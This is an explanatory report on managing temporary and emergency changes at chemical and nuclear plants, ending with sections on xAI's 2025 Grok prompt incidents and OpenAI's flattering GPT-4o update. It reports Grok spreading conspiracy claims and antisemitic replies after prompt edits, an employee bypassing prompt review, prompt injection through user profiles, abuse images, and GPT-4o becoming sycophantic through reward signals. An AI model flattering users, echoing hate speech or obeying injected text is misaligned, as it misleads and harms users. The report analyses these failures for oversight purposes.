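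That argument is about knowledge, but the NRC later interpreted the rule as being about rank. According to the NRC's *When Licensees Depart from a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), the decision passes to more senior managers if they are available, even if they have no operator's licence and no licensed operator agrees. A clear chain of command is valuable in an emergency, but this lets someone who knows less about the reactor overrule someone who knows more. Plants may require the senior manager and a licensed operator to agree, and some had already written that into their plans.

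OSHA once proposed to waive the permit for welding and other spark-producing work in the chemical industry whenever the person responsible for authorizing the work was present. Several companies and a union body objected that a manager's presence does not ensure that anyone takes the precautions, and OSHA dropped the idea.

Mundy describes companies that let staff make an emergency change through a streamlined process and assess it more fully at the first opportunity. The streamlined process must keep the core checks of the normal one, and the plant needs people competent to make the decision at every hour it runs. That is hard for the many plants that lack full engineering support at night or on weekends. Mundy does not list the core checks, but the five matters in the US rule would be a sensible minimum.

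The IAEA guide is not entirely consistent about what must happen before an urgent change. Its main text requires a safety assessment before even an urgent modification, while a footnote allows a change to go ahead on verbal approval and be reviewed later. The two are compatible if a competent person makes a quick assessment beforehand and the plant completes the normal process afterwards. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Management of change* (2024), a guide for petroleum and geothermal operators, has a similar tension. It calls for competent review and approval before any change, including an emergency one, but lets staff depart from a written procedure in a "non-routine emergency" and get approval afterwards.

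WorkSafe wants operators to inform workers when an emergency change is made and again when operations return to normal. Without the second message, which is easy to forget, a crew may keep compensating for a bypass that has been removed. Operators of American reactors must also notify the regulator. The original proposal required a telephone call before the action if time permitted, and the current rule, as NRC states it, requires notification within one hour after the departure.

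The plant does not need the regulator's agreement, however. A review group's report on Three Mile Island had recommended that plants get this agreement from the most senior NRC official available. The NRC rejected the recommendation, partly because its staff at the site might not be qualified to judge the action. It also thought that asking for agreement would shift responsibility for safety from the company to the government.

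Full review comes last, and the guidance is vague about when it must happen. The IAEA asks for it "as soon as possible", Mundy at the first opportunity, and WorkSafe wants approval "as soon as practicable". None of them gives a number of days. This is a weakness, because by the time of the review the danger that justified the haste has usually passed and the staff have other work. A company can fix this by giving the emergency approval a short expiry date, so that the change must be removed if nobody has reviewed it by then.

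If a change fails its review, WorkSafe says the operator must put the situation right as soon as it is safe to do so. Taking a clamp off a pressurized pipe, for example, could cause the leak it was fitted to stop, so the plant may have to shut down first, or add precautions and keep the clamp for a few more days. Either decision is itself a change that somebody should assess.

The review may also examine the conduct of whoever made the change, which is a separate question from whether the change should stay. A reviewer can find both that an operator was right to fit a clamp and that the clamp must now come off. The NRC said that it would carefully check whether a company had really needed to act at once, but that it would take enforcement action only if the company had acted unreasonably in the circumstances. The exception was meant to stop people hesitating in an emergency, and penalties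 for honest misjudgements would have made them hesitate again. The NRC admitted that its proposal gave plants little guidance on when they could use the exception and gave its own staff no standards for judging them afterwards.

### What happens on the expiry date

A temporary pipe stays in place after its approval expires, so somebody has to notice the date and choose whether to remove the change, review it again for a further period or make it permanent.

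Temporary changes are meant to be removed, but removing them has its own hazards. Staff need to confirm that they have restored the original arrangement, correct the drawings and tell the operators. The IAEA suggests doing this during planned shutdowns, when the equipment is already cold and out of service.

A plant that wants to keep a temporary change longer than approved should have to justify the extension and set a new end date. Reviewers need to look at the equipment as it is now, because a seal may have worn or a neighbouring unit may have changed since the first approval. To make the change permanent, the plant must follow the procedure for permanent changes and meet the full design standard. An arrangement that was acceptable for a month with a worker watching it will often not meet that standard.

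Extensions are the weak point, since a plant can keep granting them. Suppose a bypass has a 1% chance of failing in any month. Over a three-month approval the risk is about 3%, and the reviewers accept it. Each three-month extension adds about the same risk, so they have no obvious reason to refuse. After seven extensions the bypass has been in place for two years, and the chance that it would have failed at some point is about 21%, which nobody ever decided was acceptable. If the bypass is also wearing out, the risk is higher.

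A period without incident is usually poor evidence that a temporary change is safe, though it can look reassuring. The Flixborough bypass lasted two months, and a pipe with a one-in-twenty chance of failing each month would survive that long about nine times out of ten. At each renewal, reviewers should therefore ask whether they would have approved the change at the start for the total time it will have been in service.

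The IAEA's section on temporary modifications sets no maximum number of extensions, relying instead on written justification and the monthly report to the plant manager. Mundy recommends that managers track how many temporary changes are in place and how many are past their due dates. The second number is useful, but granting extensions lowers it, so it would help to count extensions too.

An American nuclear plant that cannot meet a technical specification, but is not in an emergency, can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) not to enforce the specification for a limited time. If the NRC refuses, the plant must comply unless the emergency exception applies. Under NRC guidance, staff should look carefully at repeated requests made for the same reasons and at requests that result from poor planning. A company should not be able to make a temporary allowance routine by planning badly.

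### A change form for the Flixborough pipe

The table fills in the fields OSHA suggests for a typical change form, using entries that Nypro's staff could truthfully have made about the Flixborough bypass in the last days of March 1974. "Stop" means that a reviewer should have halted the work until somebody supplied what was missing.

| Field | Entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Description and purpose | Remove Reactor 5 and join Reactors 4 and 6 with a 20-inch pipe, so that the plant can run on five reactors | Continue, after asking what other options there are |
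| Technical basis | The pipe can carry the flow, and a straight one would hold the pressure; no calculations for the bend or the bellows | Stop |
| Safety and health | Large quantities of hot, flammable liquid; cause of the crack unknown; other five reactors not inspected | Stop |
| Operating procedures | Needs instructions for five reactors and a pressure limit for the bypass | Continue once written |
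| Maintenance and inspection | No inspection planned | Continue once planned |
| Testing | Leak test at 9 kg/cm², though the safety valves open at 11 | Stop |
| Drawings | Chalk sketch on the workshop floor | Stop |
| Electrical classification (where equipment must not spark) | No obvious change | Continue |
| Training and communication | Shift crews need to know the pressure limit and what to watch for | Continue once briefed |
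| Pre-startup inspection | Pipe rests on scaffold poles; the supports sketched by the engineer are missing | Stop |
| Duration | No date | Stop |
| Approvals | No mechanical engineer available at the works | Stop |

Seven entries stop the job, but some are less reliable than others. A reviewer would see that the technical basis was inadequate only if they knew that a bent pipe between two bellows behaves differently from a straight one, and nobody at the meeting on 28 March seems to have known this. People who thought of the bypass as routine plumbing might have written only "standard pipework", or even called it a replacement in kind and not filled out a form at all.

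The blanks for the drawing, the date and the mechanical engineer's signature would have been more dependable, because a clerk could have seen that they were empty. The signature was probably the most valuable, because Nypro would have had to get it from an engineer such as Hughes at the Coal Board subsidiary, who might then have noticed the missing calculations. Mundy thinks that a risk assessment or a reviewer might also have caught the lack of supports, and that a good system would have tracked them until someone installed them.

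Filling in the date would have made the managers say when they expected to have a sixth reactor again, and given someone a reason to look at the bypass again before then. The managers could not have used an emergency route under the IAEA's or the NRC's test, because waiting would have endangered nobody.

A change form helps only if staff recognize that they are making a change. Before the large crack appeared, staff had dealt with a small leak at the reactor by spraying it with cooling water. According to Mundy, the Court found that nitrates from an additive in the water caused the steel to crack. The spraying was also a temporary change, and it made the bypass necessary. Mundy is not sure that a review would have caught the danger, since it would have needed both a chemist who knew what was in the water and an engineer who knew what nitrates can do to steel.

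## Accident records, audits and surveys of temporary changes at plants

Plant rules are based on the assumptions that temporary changes are dangerous enough to need an expiry date and that somebody will act when the date arrives. Accident files and audits describe many temporary changes that went wrong and many time limits that plants missed or never set, but they contain very few usable percentages for how often either happens.

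### What accident collections count

The Joint Research Centre runs eMARS, the database to which European governments report major chemical accidents. In 2017 it told inspectors that a "vast portion" of past chemical accidents came from failures to screen a change or analyse its effects, but gave no figure. Laughland (2018), in *Practical experience with Management of Change*, searched the same database on behalf of the engineering firm ABB. Only four of 891 reports covering 1979 to August 2017 explicitly concerned management of change.

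Laughland found it hard to believe that there were only four cases. The search had used a wide range of terms, and more than 100 entries were read individually, but Laughland concluded that the information in them was generally very poor. A search for changes will miss a report that says a flange leaked but omits that someone had recently altered it. In all four cases, the plant had not used its change procedure. In the worst, in 2011, a valve failed in an oxygen system and killed an electrician. Laughland's summaries do not describe any of the four changes as temporary or urgent, but the records are too poor to show what share of changes were.

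In *From Reports to Insights*, Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues (2026) avoided the search problem by reading every report in a smaller collection. The collection covered 81 accidents that companies reported to the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal investigator, between March 2020 and January 2025. The accidents killed 14 people. The researchers assigned each accident to one of five phases of operation, including "temporary operations", meaning temporary measures taken because of a process upset. They put 41 accidents in normal operation and 25 in maintenance. The remaining 15 cover startup, shutdown and temporary operations together, so at most 19% of the accidents happened during temporary operations.

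That upper limit applies only to a narrow category. By these definitions, Flixborough would count as a startup accident because the bypass broke during a restart, while a temporary hose that burst on an ordinary working day would probably count as normal operation. Al-Douri and colleagues also coded management of change as one of 18 possible contributing factors, and it was not among the four most common. But a temporary clamp that corrodes through might be coded as a failure of maintenance, change management or both, depending on what the accident report mentions.

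An older study of 68 Chemical Safety Board investigations, described by the consultancy Primatech, ranked problems with abnormal or non-routine work among the top issues. That category includes more than temporary changes. About 40% of the accidents happened in processes that the US process safety rule covers, so the rule's requirements for managing change did not apply to most of them.

Nuclear records are better, because plants must report many faults that hurt nobody. Zerger (2012), in *Analysis of Events related to Modifications of Nuclear Power Plants*, identified 769 events connected with permanent and temporary modifications in international, American, French and German files. In the international file, 41% of the events arose from the design of the modification and 29% from its installation. Zerger sorted events by stage and type of component, but the published summary does not give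 the share of events that involved temporary modifications.

### Later accidents with temporary arrangements

In its Process Safety Beacon, a one-page bulletin for plant workers, AIChE (2012) describes a fire that resulted from a change to a pressure gauge connection. A filter on a pump inlet kept plugging, and staff wanted to read the pressure there from the control room as well as at the pump. To save time, they used light tubing to attach an electronic transmitter to the existing gauge connection. They considered the installation temporary and did not carry out a management of change review.

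The pump's vibration made the gauge at the end of the tubing swing back and forth. Staff later fixed the plugging and no longer needed the transmitter, but they did not remove it. About three years after the installation, the tubing ruptured. Material at 360°C escaped and caught fire, and the fire destroyed the plant. AIChE does not name the site or give a death toll.

An expiry date would have been especially useful here, because the tubing no longer had a purpose by the end and anyone who reviewed it would have seen that. At Flixborough, the managers needed the bypass to keep producing, so they would have had a reason to extend the date.

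HSE's *Temporary equipment offshore*, guidance for inspectors of oil and gas platforms, describes a temporary flexible flowline that failed even though an onshore team had carried out a hazard study beforehand. Sand in the oil or gas wore through the line, which the crew had run through an open doorway, so flammable gas could spread into the next module. The drawings used in the study did not show a set of vanes in the line that probably contributed to the failure. HSE asks whether involving someone who knew the platform, or visiting it, would have revealed the vanes.

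Some temporary changes are too short for an expiry date to help. On 24 November 1998 a storm cut the power at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and left a coking drum about 7% full of hot, tarry oil. The pipe into it plugged, so the operators could not cool the drum in the usual way. After a similar interruption in 1996, an internal team had recommended written procedures for emptying partly filled drums, but nobody had finished them.

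The next morning the supervisor and operators met without an engineer. The sensors on the outside of the drum read about 230°F (110°C), compared with 800°F (427°C) for a typical full drum, and part of the bottom flange felt cool. They decided to inject some steam and open the drum. But only the material near the walls had cooled, and hot vapour burst out of the bottom and ignited, killing the supervisor, an operator and four contractors. According to the US Chemical Safety Board (2001), a calculation would have shown that the contents needed weeks to cool.

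The same bulletin covers an explosion six weeks earlier at the CONDEA Vista detergent-chemicals plant in Baltimore, where sludge had blocked the outlet of a reactor. A chemist and an engineer recommended dissolving the sludge with water, although the chemist's tests had shown that it reacted with water. After they had gone home, the day shift supervisor and the process supervisor agreed by telephone to try a short burst of steam. The one-line written instruction to the night shift did not make clear that the burst should be short. The night crew injected steam continuously, and within minutes the reactor exploded, injuring four people and causing about $13 million in damage.

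The Board concluded that neither case was an emergency requiring a rapid decision. In both, staff had time for a proper review beforehand, and a review afterwards would have come too late.

### Whether plants keep to their time limits

Laughland lists the findings of ABB's audits and reviews at five sites, three of which had a weakness in how they handled temporary changes. A British gas terminal needed to define how it would track them, and a refinery needed to set a time limit for them. A chemical plant in the Middle East needed a routine review of open changes, partly to stop temporary ones running past their end dates. Five sites are too few to represent an industry, and these were hardly typical, since insurers had raised concerns at two and a third had asked for its audit after a serious incident.

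The auditors also told the refinery to set up formal arrangements for emergency changes. Without them, a site has no reliable list of emergency changes awaiting full review, so nobody can tell how many never received one. None of the five sets of findings includes a count of unreviewed emergency changes or overdue temporary ones.

HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)* tells inspectors of offshore platforms to watch for temporary changes that operators keep "updating" and that stay live far beyond the permitted time. Its example is equipment installed for longer than the company's own limit, such as six months, with no permanent change under way. The warning suggests that inspectors have found this problem, but the guide gives no figure for how often.

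American enforcement figures are more precise but measure something different. Between 2007 and 2011 OSHA inspected US refineries in a national programme, spending about 1,000 hours on a typical inspection. Management of change accounted for 92 citations, or 9% of the total. Of these, 39 were for failing to establish or implement a change procedure. Laughland lists the 12 most frequently cited provisions, each with at least 24 citations, and the requirement to consider how long a change will last is not among them.

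The US rule gives inspectors only a weak case against an overdue change, so refineries may still have missed their dates. Airhart (2019), in *Managing Process Changes*, reports that OSHA considers failure to document time limits for temporary changes a common form of non-compliance. Airhart gives no numbers and runs a company that sells software for tracking changes.

### The numbers plants track

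Plant staff can learn more about their plant's temporary changes from their own counts than from any national database. Mundy recommends counting the temporary changes in place and those past their expiry dates. Staff can also count permanent changes still open after six months.

A low first count can mislead because it includes only the changes that staff recorded. Laughland notes that paper forms often get lost between offices. HSE's inspectors therefore ask for the register of changes and also examine a temporary change to see whether the plant is maintaining and inspecting it. HSE's guidance on temporary equipment describes a high-pressure hose that carried injection water to wells for weeks or months at a time. Routine maintenance included replacing the hose's support straps every six months, but the operator had never reviewed whether the hose should still count as temporary.

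A count of overdue changes is reliable only if every temporary change has a time limit. The refinery that set no time limits could truthfully have reported no overdue temporary changes. A manager who sees a count of zero should therefore check how many changes have no time limit.

The third count covers changes already in use but unfinished. HSE lists tasks that operators leave undone, including updating procedures and drawings, training staff, removing redundant equipment and revising pipe supports after startup. Some of these are paperwork, but an unfinished pipe support can be as dangerous as an expired bypass. Zerger recommends that nuclear plants set a time limit for completing each modification and regularly review those still open.

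These counts can improve quickly. Laughland cites a chemical industry guide in which one company reduced its uncompleted changes from 120 to zero by 2007, but the figure alone does not show whether staff finished the work properly or simply closed the files.

### Why accident files cannot give a failure rate

Accident databases cannot show how often temporary changes fail, because they record accidents and not the total number of changes. A temporary pipe that carried liquid for a month and was removed on time will not appear in them. The French government's database, ARIA, is also openly selective about which accidents it includes. It favours events that offer lessons, although its staff now record accidents at high-risk sites systematically.

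Mechanical parts featured in 41% of the international reports, more than any other group of components. Zerger warned against concluding that modifications to them fail more often, because the number of modifications made to each group was not available.

In an invented example, a country's accident files contain 20 accidents caused by changes, five by temporary changes and 15 by permanent ones. The table gives two histories that could have produced these numbers.

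| Invented figures | Temporary changes made | Accident rate | Permanent changes made | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History A | 1,000 | 0.5% | 9,000 | 0.17% |
| History B | 5,000 | 0.1% | 5,000 | 0.3% |

A temporary change is three times as likely as a permanent one to cause an accident in history A, but a third as likely in history B. The accident files are identical in both histories, so an investigator could not tell from them which one was true.

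How long a change stays in place also matters. Suppose that in history B a temporary change lasts three months on average and a permanent one five years. The temporary changes have one accident for every 3,000 months of service, and the permanent ones have one for every 20,000. Temporary changes look safer per change but are almost seven times as dangerous per month. The monthly figure is more useful for setting an expiry date.

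The same difficulty affects claims about overdue changes. Even if four of the five temporary changes that caused accidents were past their dates, that would not show that being overdue raised the risk. Overdue changes might also have made up four-fifths of all the time that temporary changes spent in service, in which case being overdue would have made no difference to the risk.

Plants' registers could supply the missing numbers if they included start and removal dates, and a regulator could compare them with accident reports. Some faults would still be missed. In the 69 international nuclear reports that gave an installation date, people took about four years on average to discover the fault. If faults in temporary changes stay hidden for a similar time, a plant will often remove a defective change before anyone notices the fault, and will record the change as a success.

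### Whether heavy procedures drive people to bypass them

Plant staff often complain that management of change is too slow. Laughland reports that people interviewed by ABB called thorough systems overly bureaucratic because several departments had to sign, and said they "just want to get the job done". Laughland worries that such people will find shortcuts. Some of the burden may come from companies adding signatures to make up for experienced staff they have lost, in which case plants with the least knowledgeable reviewers would have the longest forms.

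The objection is plausible, and the temporary route may be one of the shortcuts. Zerger warns plants not to use it for permanent modifications, because it may allow a "lighter" technical review. HSE's guidance on temporary equipment describes prolonged use of such equipment as potentially "a cheap opt-out" from proper engineering. If the permanent procedure takes months and the temporary one takes days, an engineer in a hurry has a reason to call a change temporary and extend it later.

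There is good evidence that people skip procedures, but much less evidence that they do so because the procedures are long. Al-Douri and colleagues found five accidents in which someone had intentionally omitted a step, but they counted steps in any kind of procedure and do not report how burdensome the steps were. OSHA's 39 citations group companies that had no change procedure with companies that had one but did not use it.

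Sometimes people bypass a procedure because they do not realize that it applies, and a shorter form would not help in such cases. Zerger describes workers at a nuclear plant who removed an unused wire without treating the job as a modification. They accidentally cut the wire next to it, and a pump that injects emergency cooling water later failed to start from the control room.

A review does not prevent an accident if it misses the dangerous property. According to ARIA (2019), a French chemical plant tested aluminium hydroxide from a new supplier before using it in 2013, but concentrated on particle size. The new material was more reactive than the old one, and the reaction ran out of control and threw two tonnes of hot liquid out of the reactor. Testing how much heat the material released would have been more useful than getting several extra approvals.

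ABB's auditors told the Middle Eastern plant to develop a short form for minor changes, and Laughland suggests that other companies could do the same. This seems sensible as long as a competent person decides which changes are minor. A plant could check whether the short form reduces bypassing of the change procedure by comparing its work orders and installed equipment with its change register, before and after introducing the form. ABB recommended a similar check at a British power station, to see whether staff were following the procedure. Counting forms alone would not be enough, since the number could rise because people had stopped evading the procedure or because they had made more changes.

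## xAI's accounts of the 2025 changes to Grok

When a change to a chatbot goes wrong, outsiders usually have to rely on the company's explanation. xAI gave explanations for three changes to Grok in 2025. Grok has its own website and apps, but the May and July failures involved its account on X, the social network xAI also owns, where it replies publicly to posts.

### February: an instruction to ignore critical sources

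In February 2025 the system prompt of Grok 3, which xAI had released on 17 February, included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat reported that an X user posting as Wyatt Walls had shared screenshots of it. Users could find the instruction because a Grok setting displays the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quoted a news report of an exchange in which the instruction appeared in Grok's working, but Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the biggest source of disinformation on X.

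Igor Babuschkin, the cofounder who ran xAI's engineering, responded on 23 February that an employee had made the edit, thinking it would help, and that xAI had reversed it once people pointed it out. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI did not say when the edit took effect, but it cannot have been in Grok 3's public prompt for more than about six days.

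It is still unclear whether the edit broke xAI's rules. Babuschkin said he wished the employee had asked first, but he did not mention a review process in the posts that reporters quoted.

Babuschkin also said that xAI left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. But The Decoder (2025), an AI news site, pointed out that the prompt contained an instruction not to display it. Babuschkin said this was only to keep the text from appearing in answers by accident. By July the post about openness had disappeared from X, according to Willison.

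### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

At about 3:15 am Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, someone edited the prompt of the Grok account on X. The account then began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, in reply to questions about a baseball player's performance and a picture of a dog. When users complained that this was off topic, the bot apologized and then brought up the conspiracy theory again. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Aric Toler of the New York Times first documented the behaviour, and CNBC and Gizmodo confirmed it.

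Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the edit to Grok's prompt lasted several hours. xAI restored the earlier prompt, and X appears to have deleted many of the replies. xAI published its explanation on Thursday night, more than a day and a half after the edit, which it called unauthorized and a violation of company policies.

xAI has never published the altered text. It said only that the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The version that circulated online came from Grok itself, after users asked about its instructions. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot can invent a plausible prompt.

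Without the text of the edit, nobody outside xAI can tell which replies it caused. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that this was a side effect of the edit, which had reportedly included an instruction to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". But Newsday reported that the approved prompt, which xAI published the same day, contained a similar line: "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". The Holocaust reply could therefore have come from wording that xAI had approved.

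### July: antisemitic replies after an update

xAI made two changes to Grok in early July, and early reports naturally focused on the one that people could see. This was an edit to the published prompt. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) dates it to the weekend of 5 July, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, quotes a programmer who dated it to Monday 7 July. The new lines called for Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated.

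The other change was to the code that assembles the bot's instructions. According to an xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update accidentally restored a set of "deprecated" instructions, meaning retired but not deleted.

| Date and Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5–7 July | xAI adds the lines on media bias and "politically incorrect" claims |
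| 7 July, about 11 pm | The code update brings back the retired instructions |
| 8 July, morning | xAI notices bad replies and begins to investigate |
| 8 July, about 3 pm | xAI disables the bot, 16 hours after the code update |
| 8 July | xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line from the prompt |
| 11 July, late evening | xAI publishes its explanation |

During those 16 hours the bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's engineers ran ablations, tests in which they removed parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour changed. They blamed three of the retired lines: a description of the bot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said that these lines had led the bot to echo hate speech from posts in the same thread.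 The company deleted the old code, reorganized the system and promised to publish the new prompt.

This explanation is more specific than the one in May, but xAI did not publish the test results. In the parts Engadget quotes, xAI also did not say how much the prompt edit had contributed. Willison had initially suspected that edit, but he also passed on an objection from the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a prompt alone could make other companies' models produce racist output. Willison answered that even if the prompt did trigger the behaviour, xAI must have been much less careful about its model's safety than its competitors were. If so, reviewers need to test new wording on the actual model, because they cannot tell from reading it how that model will respond.

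xAI called the July change an "update" and did not describe it as unauthorized. It appears to have been an approved release with an effect that nobody expected, although xAI did not say who had approved it. The retired instructions resemble the disused gauge tubing in AIChE's bulletin, which staff never removed. Old text in a code base is harmless until somebody reconnects it, so deleting it should be part of closing out a change.

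xAI also had to patch Grok 4, a new model it released on 9 July. Asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" jokes. Asked what it thought about a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion. xAI added prompt lines against both habits and explained them on 15 July, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported. It gave no date for reviewing the new lines. In September, researchers testing a way to detect ideological shifts in chatbots from outside used a Grok 4 prompt as their neutral baseline. The copy they printed in *Don't Change My View* (2025) as the "original" prompt includes one of the July patches. Within about two months, a hurried fix had come to look like part of the design.

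### Two readings of the May edit

xAI's wording suggests that a lone employee broke the rules in May. The company had a review process for prompt changes, and someone got around it. The hour might also suggest that the person wanted to avoid attention, though engineers at AI companies work at odd times and may have been in another time zone.

The same statement also contains the best evidence that the process was weak. xAI promised to "ensure that xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review", which implies that until then at least one of them could. In May, for the second time in three months, someone had changed Grok's prompt without the approval the company wanted. Either the review process already existed in February and someone bypassed it then, or xAI introduced it afterwards and it failed within three months.

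Both readings can be true, since an employee can break a rule that the company has done little to enforce. But the evidence for a weak process is much stronger, because it comes from xAI's own admission and holds no matter who made the edit or why. The claim that the person acted alone rests only on the company's word. The phrase "rogue employee" does not appear in xAI's statement. VentureBeat quotes it from a reply by Grok, and Grok's replies are not evidence of what happened inside the company.

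Some people suspected Musk, who had often promoted similar claims about South Africa. Gizmodo considered the timing and Musk's whereabouts but had no proof that he was involved. An edit ordered by an owner or senior manager would have been unauthorized only if xAI's review rules applied to that person too. xAI did not say whether the rules applied to everyone.

The two readings call for different remedies. Dismissing one employee would address a breach by that person, but another employee could still make the same edit. A technical block would stop both a malicious employee and a well-meaning one, like the person Babuschkin described in February.

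### Whether the published prompts matched the live ones

After the May edit, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to let the public comment on every change. It posted the first prompts immediately.

Within two months, the published copy proved incomplete. In its apology for the July failure, xAI quoted a line about offending people who are politically correct and blamed it for the failure. Willison searched the repository's history and found that the line had never appeared there. Outsiders discovered this gap only because xAI had quoted the line. xAI was updating the repository by hand, so staff could change the live instructions without changing the public copy. Willison recommended updating the repository automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

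xAI did publish its mid-July fixes. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think about system prompts, reproduces excerpts from several updates made within one week. Later activity was much slower. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, showed that nobody had updated it for about six months. If xAI changed any of those prompts in that time, the public copy was out of date. The tracker cannot show whether it did.

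The public's side of the arrangement is even harder to judge. In the previous 30 days, the tracker recorded three new issues (comments or complaints) but no pull requests, the usual way to propose an edit on GitHub. That month's activity does not show how well xAI handled earlier proposals.

Even an accurate copy of the prompt would not show changes made to Grok by other means. The Decoder reported that after xAI removed the February instruction, Grok still gave softer answers about Musk and Trump than it had before. In April tests, it no longer named them as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. xAI may have retrained the model or adjusted it in some other way, or the answers may have shifted for reasons unconnected with Musk. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about such controls.

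Other companies' published prompts may be incomplete too. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compares five prompts that Anthropic published with leaked versions for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Most of the extra text concerned tools and technical procedures. Safety policy made up about 35% of the published text but only 9% of the leaked text, so someone who read only the published prompts would overestimate its share of the whole. But for four of the five models, the leaked file contained at least 76% of the published wording, so the published prompts were mostly genuine, if the leaked files can be trusted.

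A published prompt can still help users find out why a bot is behaving strangely. If the cause is in the published text, they can identify it within minutes, as they did with the visible prompt in February. Otherwise they learn very little, because the cause could be an unpublished line, the model's training or something a user wrote.

### The extra checks and the monitoring team

xAI also promised additional checks on prompt changes, but its May statement did not describe them. The July update reached users less than eight weeks later. If it went through the new checks, they did not catch the problem, perhaps because the retired instructions were already in the code and did not appear in the edit under review. If the checks covered only the prompt file, a code update could have avoided them without anyone breaking a rule.

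xAI did not blame the July failure on an unauthorized edit, and the later incidents below seem to have had other causes. The checks may have worked, or nobody may have tried to get around them. An outsider would need xAI's change records to tell. A former engineer, Devin Kim, has sued xAI for wrongful dismissal, claiming to have complained repeatedly that the company neglected safety while developing Grok. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Kim lost the job in September 2025, before a planned presentation to xAI's leadership. No court had tested the claims when the suit became public in June 2026, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026), and the reported complaints are about safety in general rather than prompt approvals.

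Third, xAI promised a team that would watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to incidents that automated systems missed. The faulty July update was an early test of this promise. It went live at about 11 pm, and xAI says it noticed bad replies the next morning. xAI disabled the bot at about 3 pm, at least three hours after noticing them. It did not say whether the monitoring team, an automated system or angry users raised the alarm. If the team was on duty that night, either there were few bad replies to see or the team missed them.

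### Later incidents and regulators

The most serious later failure came in late 2025 and early 2026, when X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, and that the European Commission is investigating. IBTimes UK reported in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) that Grok was still hosting sexualized fakes of famous women months after xAI had pledged to act.

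In August 2026 Grok falsely accused Musk of viewing child sexual abuse material and called for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) attributes this to the bot repeating inflammatory text that users had put in their profiles. Willison had warned in February 2025 that people could plant instructions for Grok in ordinary posts on X. This can happen without any edit by xAI staff, so requiring approval for staff edits would not prevent it. Dent's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a flaw in Grok Build, a coding tool from xAI (now called SpaceXSI), leaked sensitive data from thousands of users.

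Regulators have mostly focused on Grok's output. After the July failure, a Turkish court ordered a ban on Grok and Poland's digital minister planned to report it to the European Commission, according to Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. The Commission's investigation of the images may produce findings on how xAI assesses risk, but it is unlikely to establish who edited a prompt in May 2025.

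### How far to trust a company's own statement

xAI's May statement is less than 200 words long. It names nobody, and xAI released no logs with it and appointed no outside investigator. The company said that it had carried out a "thorough investigation", but this took less than two days and involved no public questioning of witnesses like the Flixborough court's.

The admission in xAI's statement that someone circumvented its review process is probably true, because a company has little reason to invent such a failure. Outsiders could also compare the time of the edit with the time of the first strange replies. The claim that the edit was "unauthorized" deserves less trust, because it moves the blame from the company to an individual and only xAI has the records that could confirm it. xAI also did not give a motive in the statement or say whether the person faced any consequences.

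Research that relies on such a statement has the same gaps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses the May edit, as xAI described it, to illustrate how a prompt can "inadvertently encourage undesirable behavior". By xAI's account, someone had written an instruction to give a particular political answer, which is unlikely to have been accidental, though the topic's spread into conversations about dogs and baseball may have been inadvertent.

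xAI may have had good reasons not to name the employee, who could have faced threats. It could still have published the altered text, the person's role and a log showing who had access and which approval was missing. An outside investigator could have checked the log without making the name public. The July statement shows how much even a little detail helps, since Willison could check the published prompts against it only because xAI had quoted the exact lines it blamed.

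## AI companies' reports on urgent fixes and rollbacks

OpenAI and Anthropic have explained some of their failures in much more detail than xAI did. Most of these failures came from authorized changes that staff had tested before release. Their accounts include enough dates to show how long the companies took to notice a problem and how long they then took to undo it.

### How a flattering update passed its tests

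OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent information. During post-training, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that the new signal and the other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

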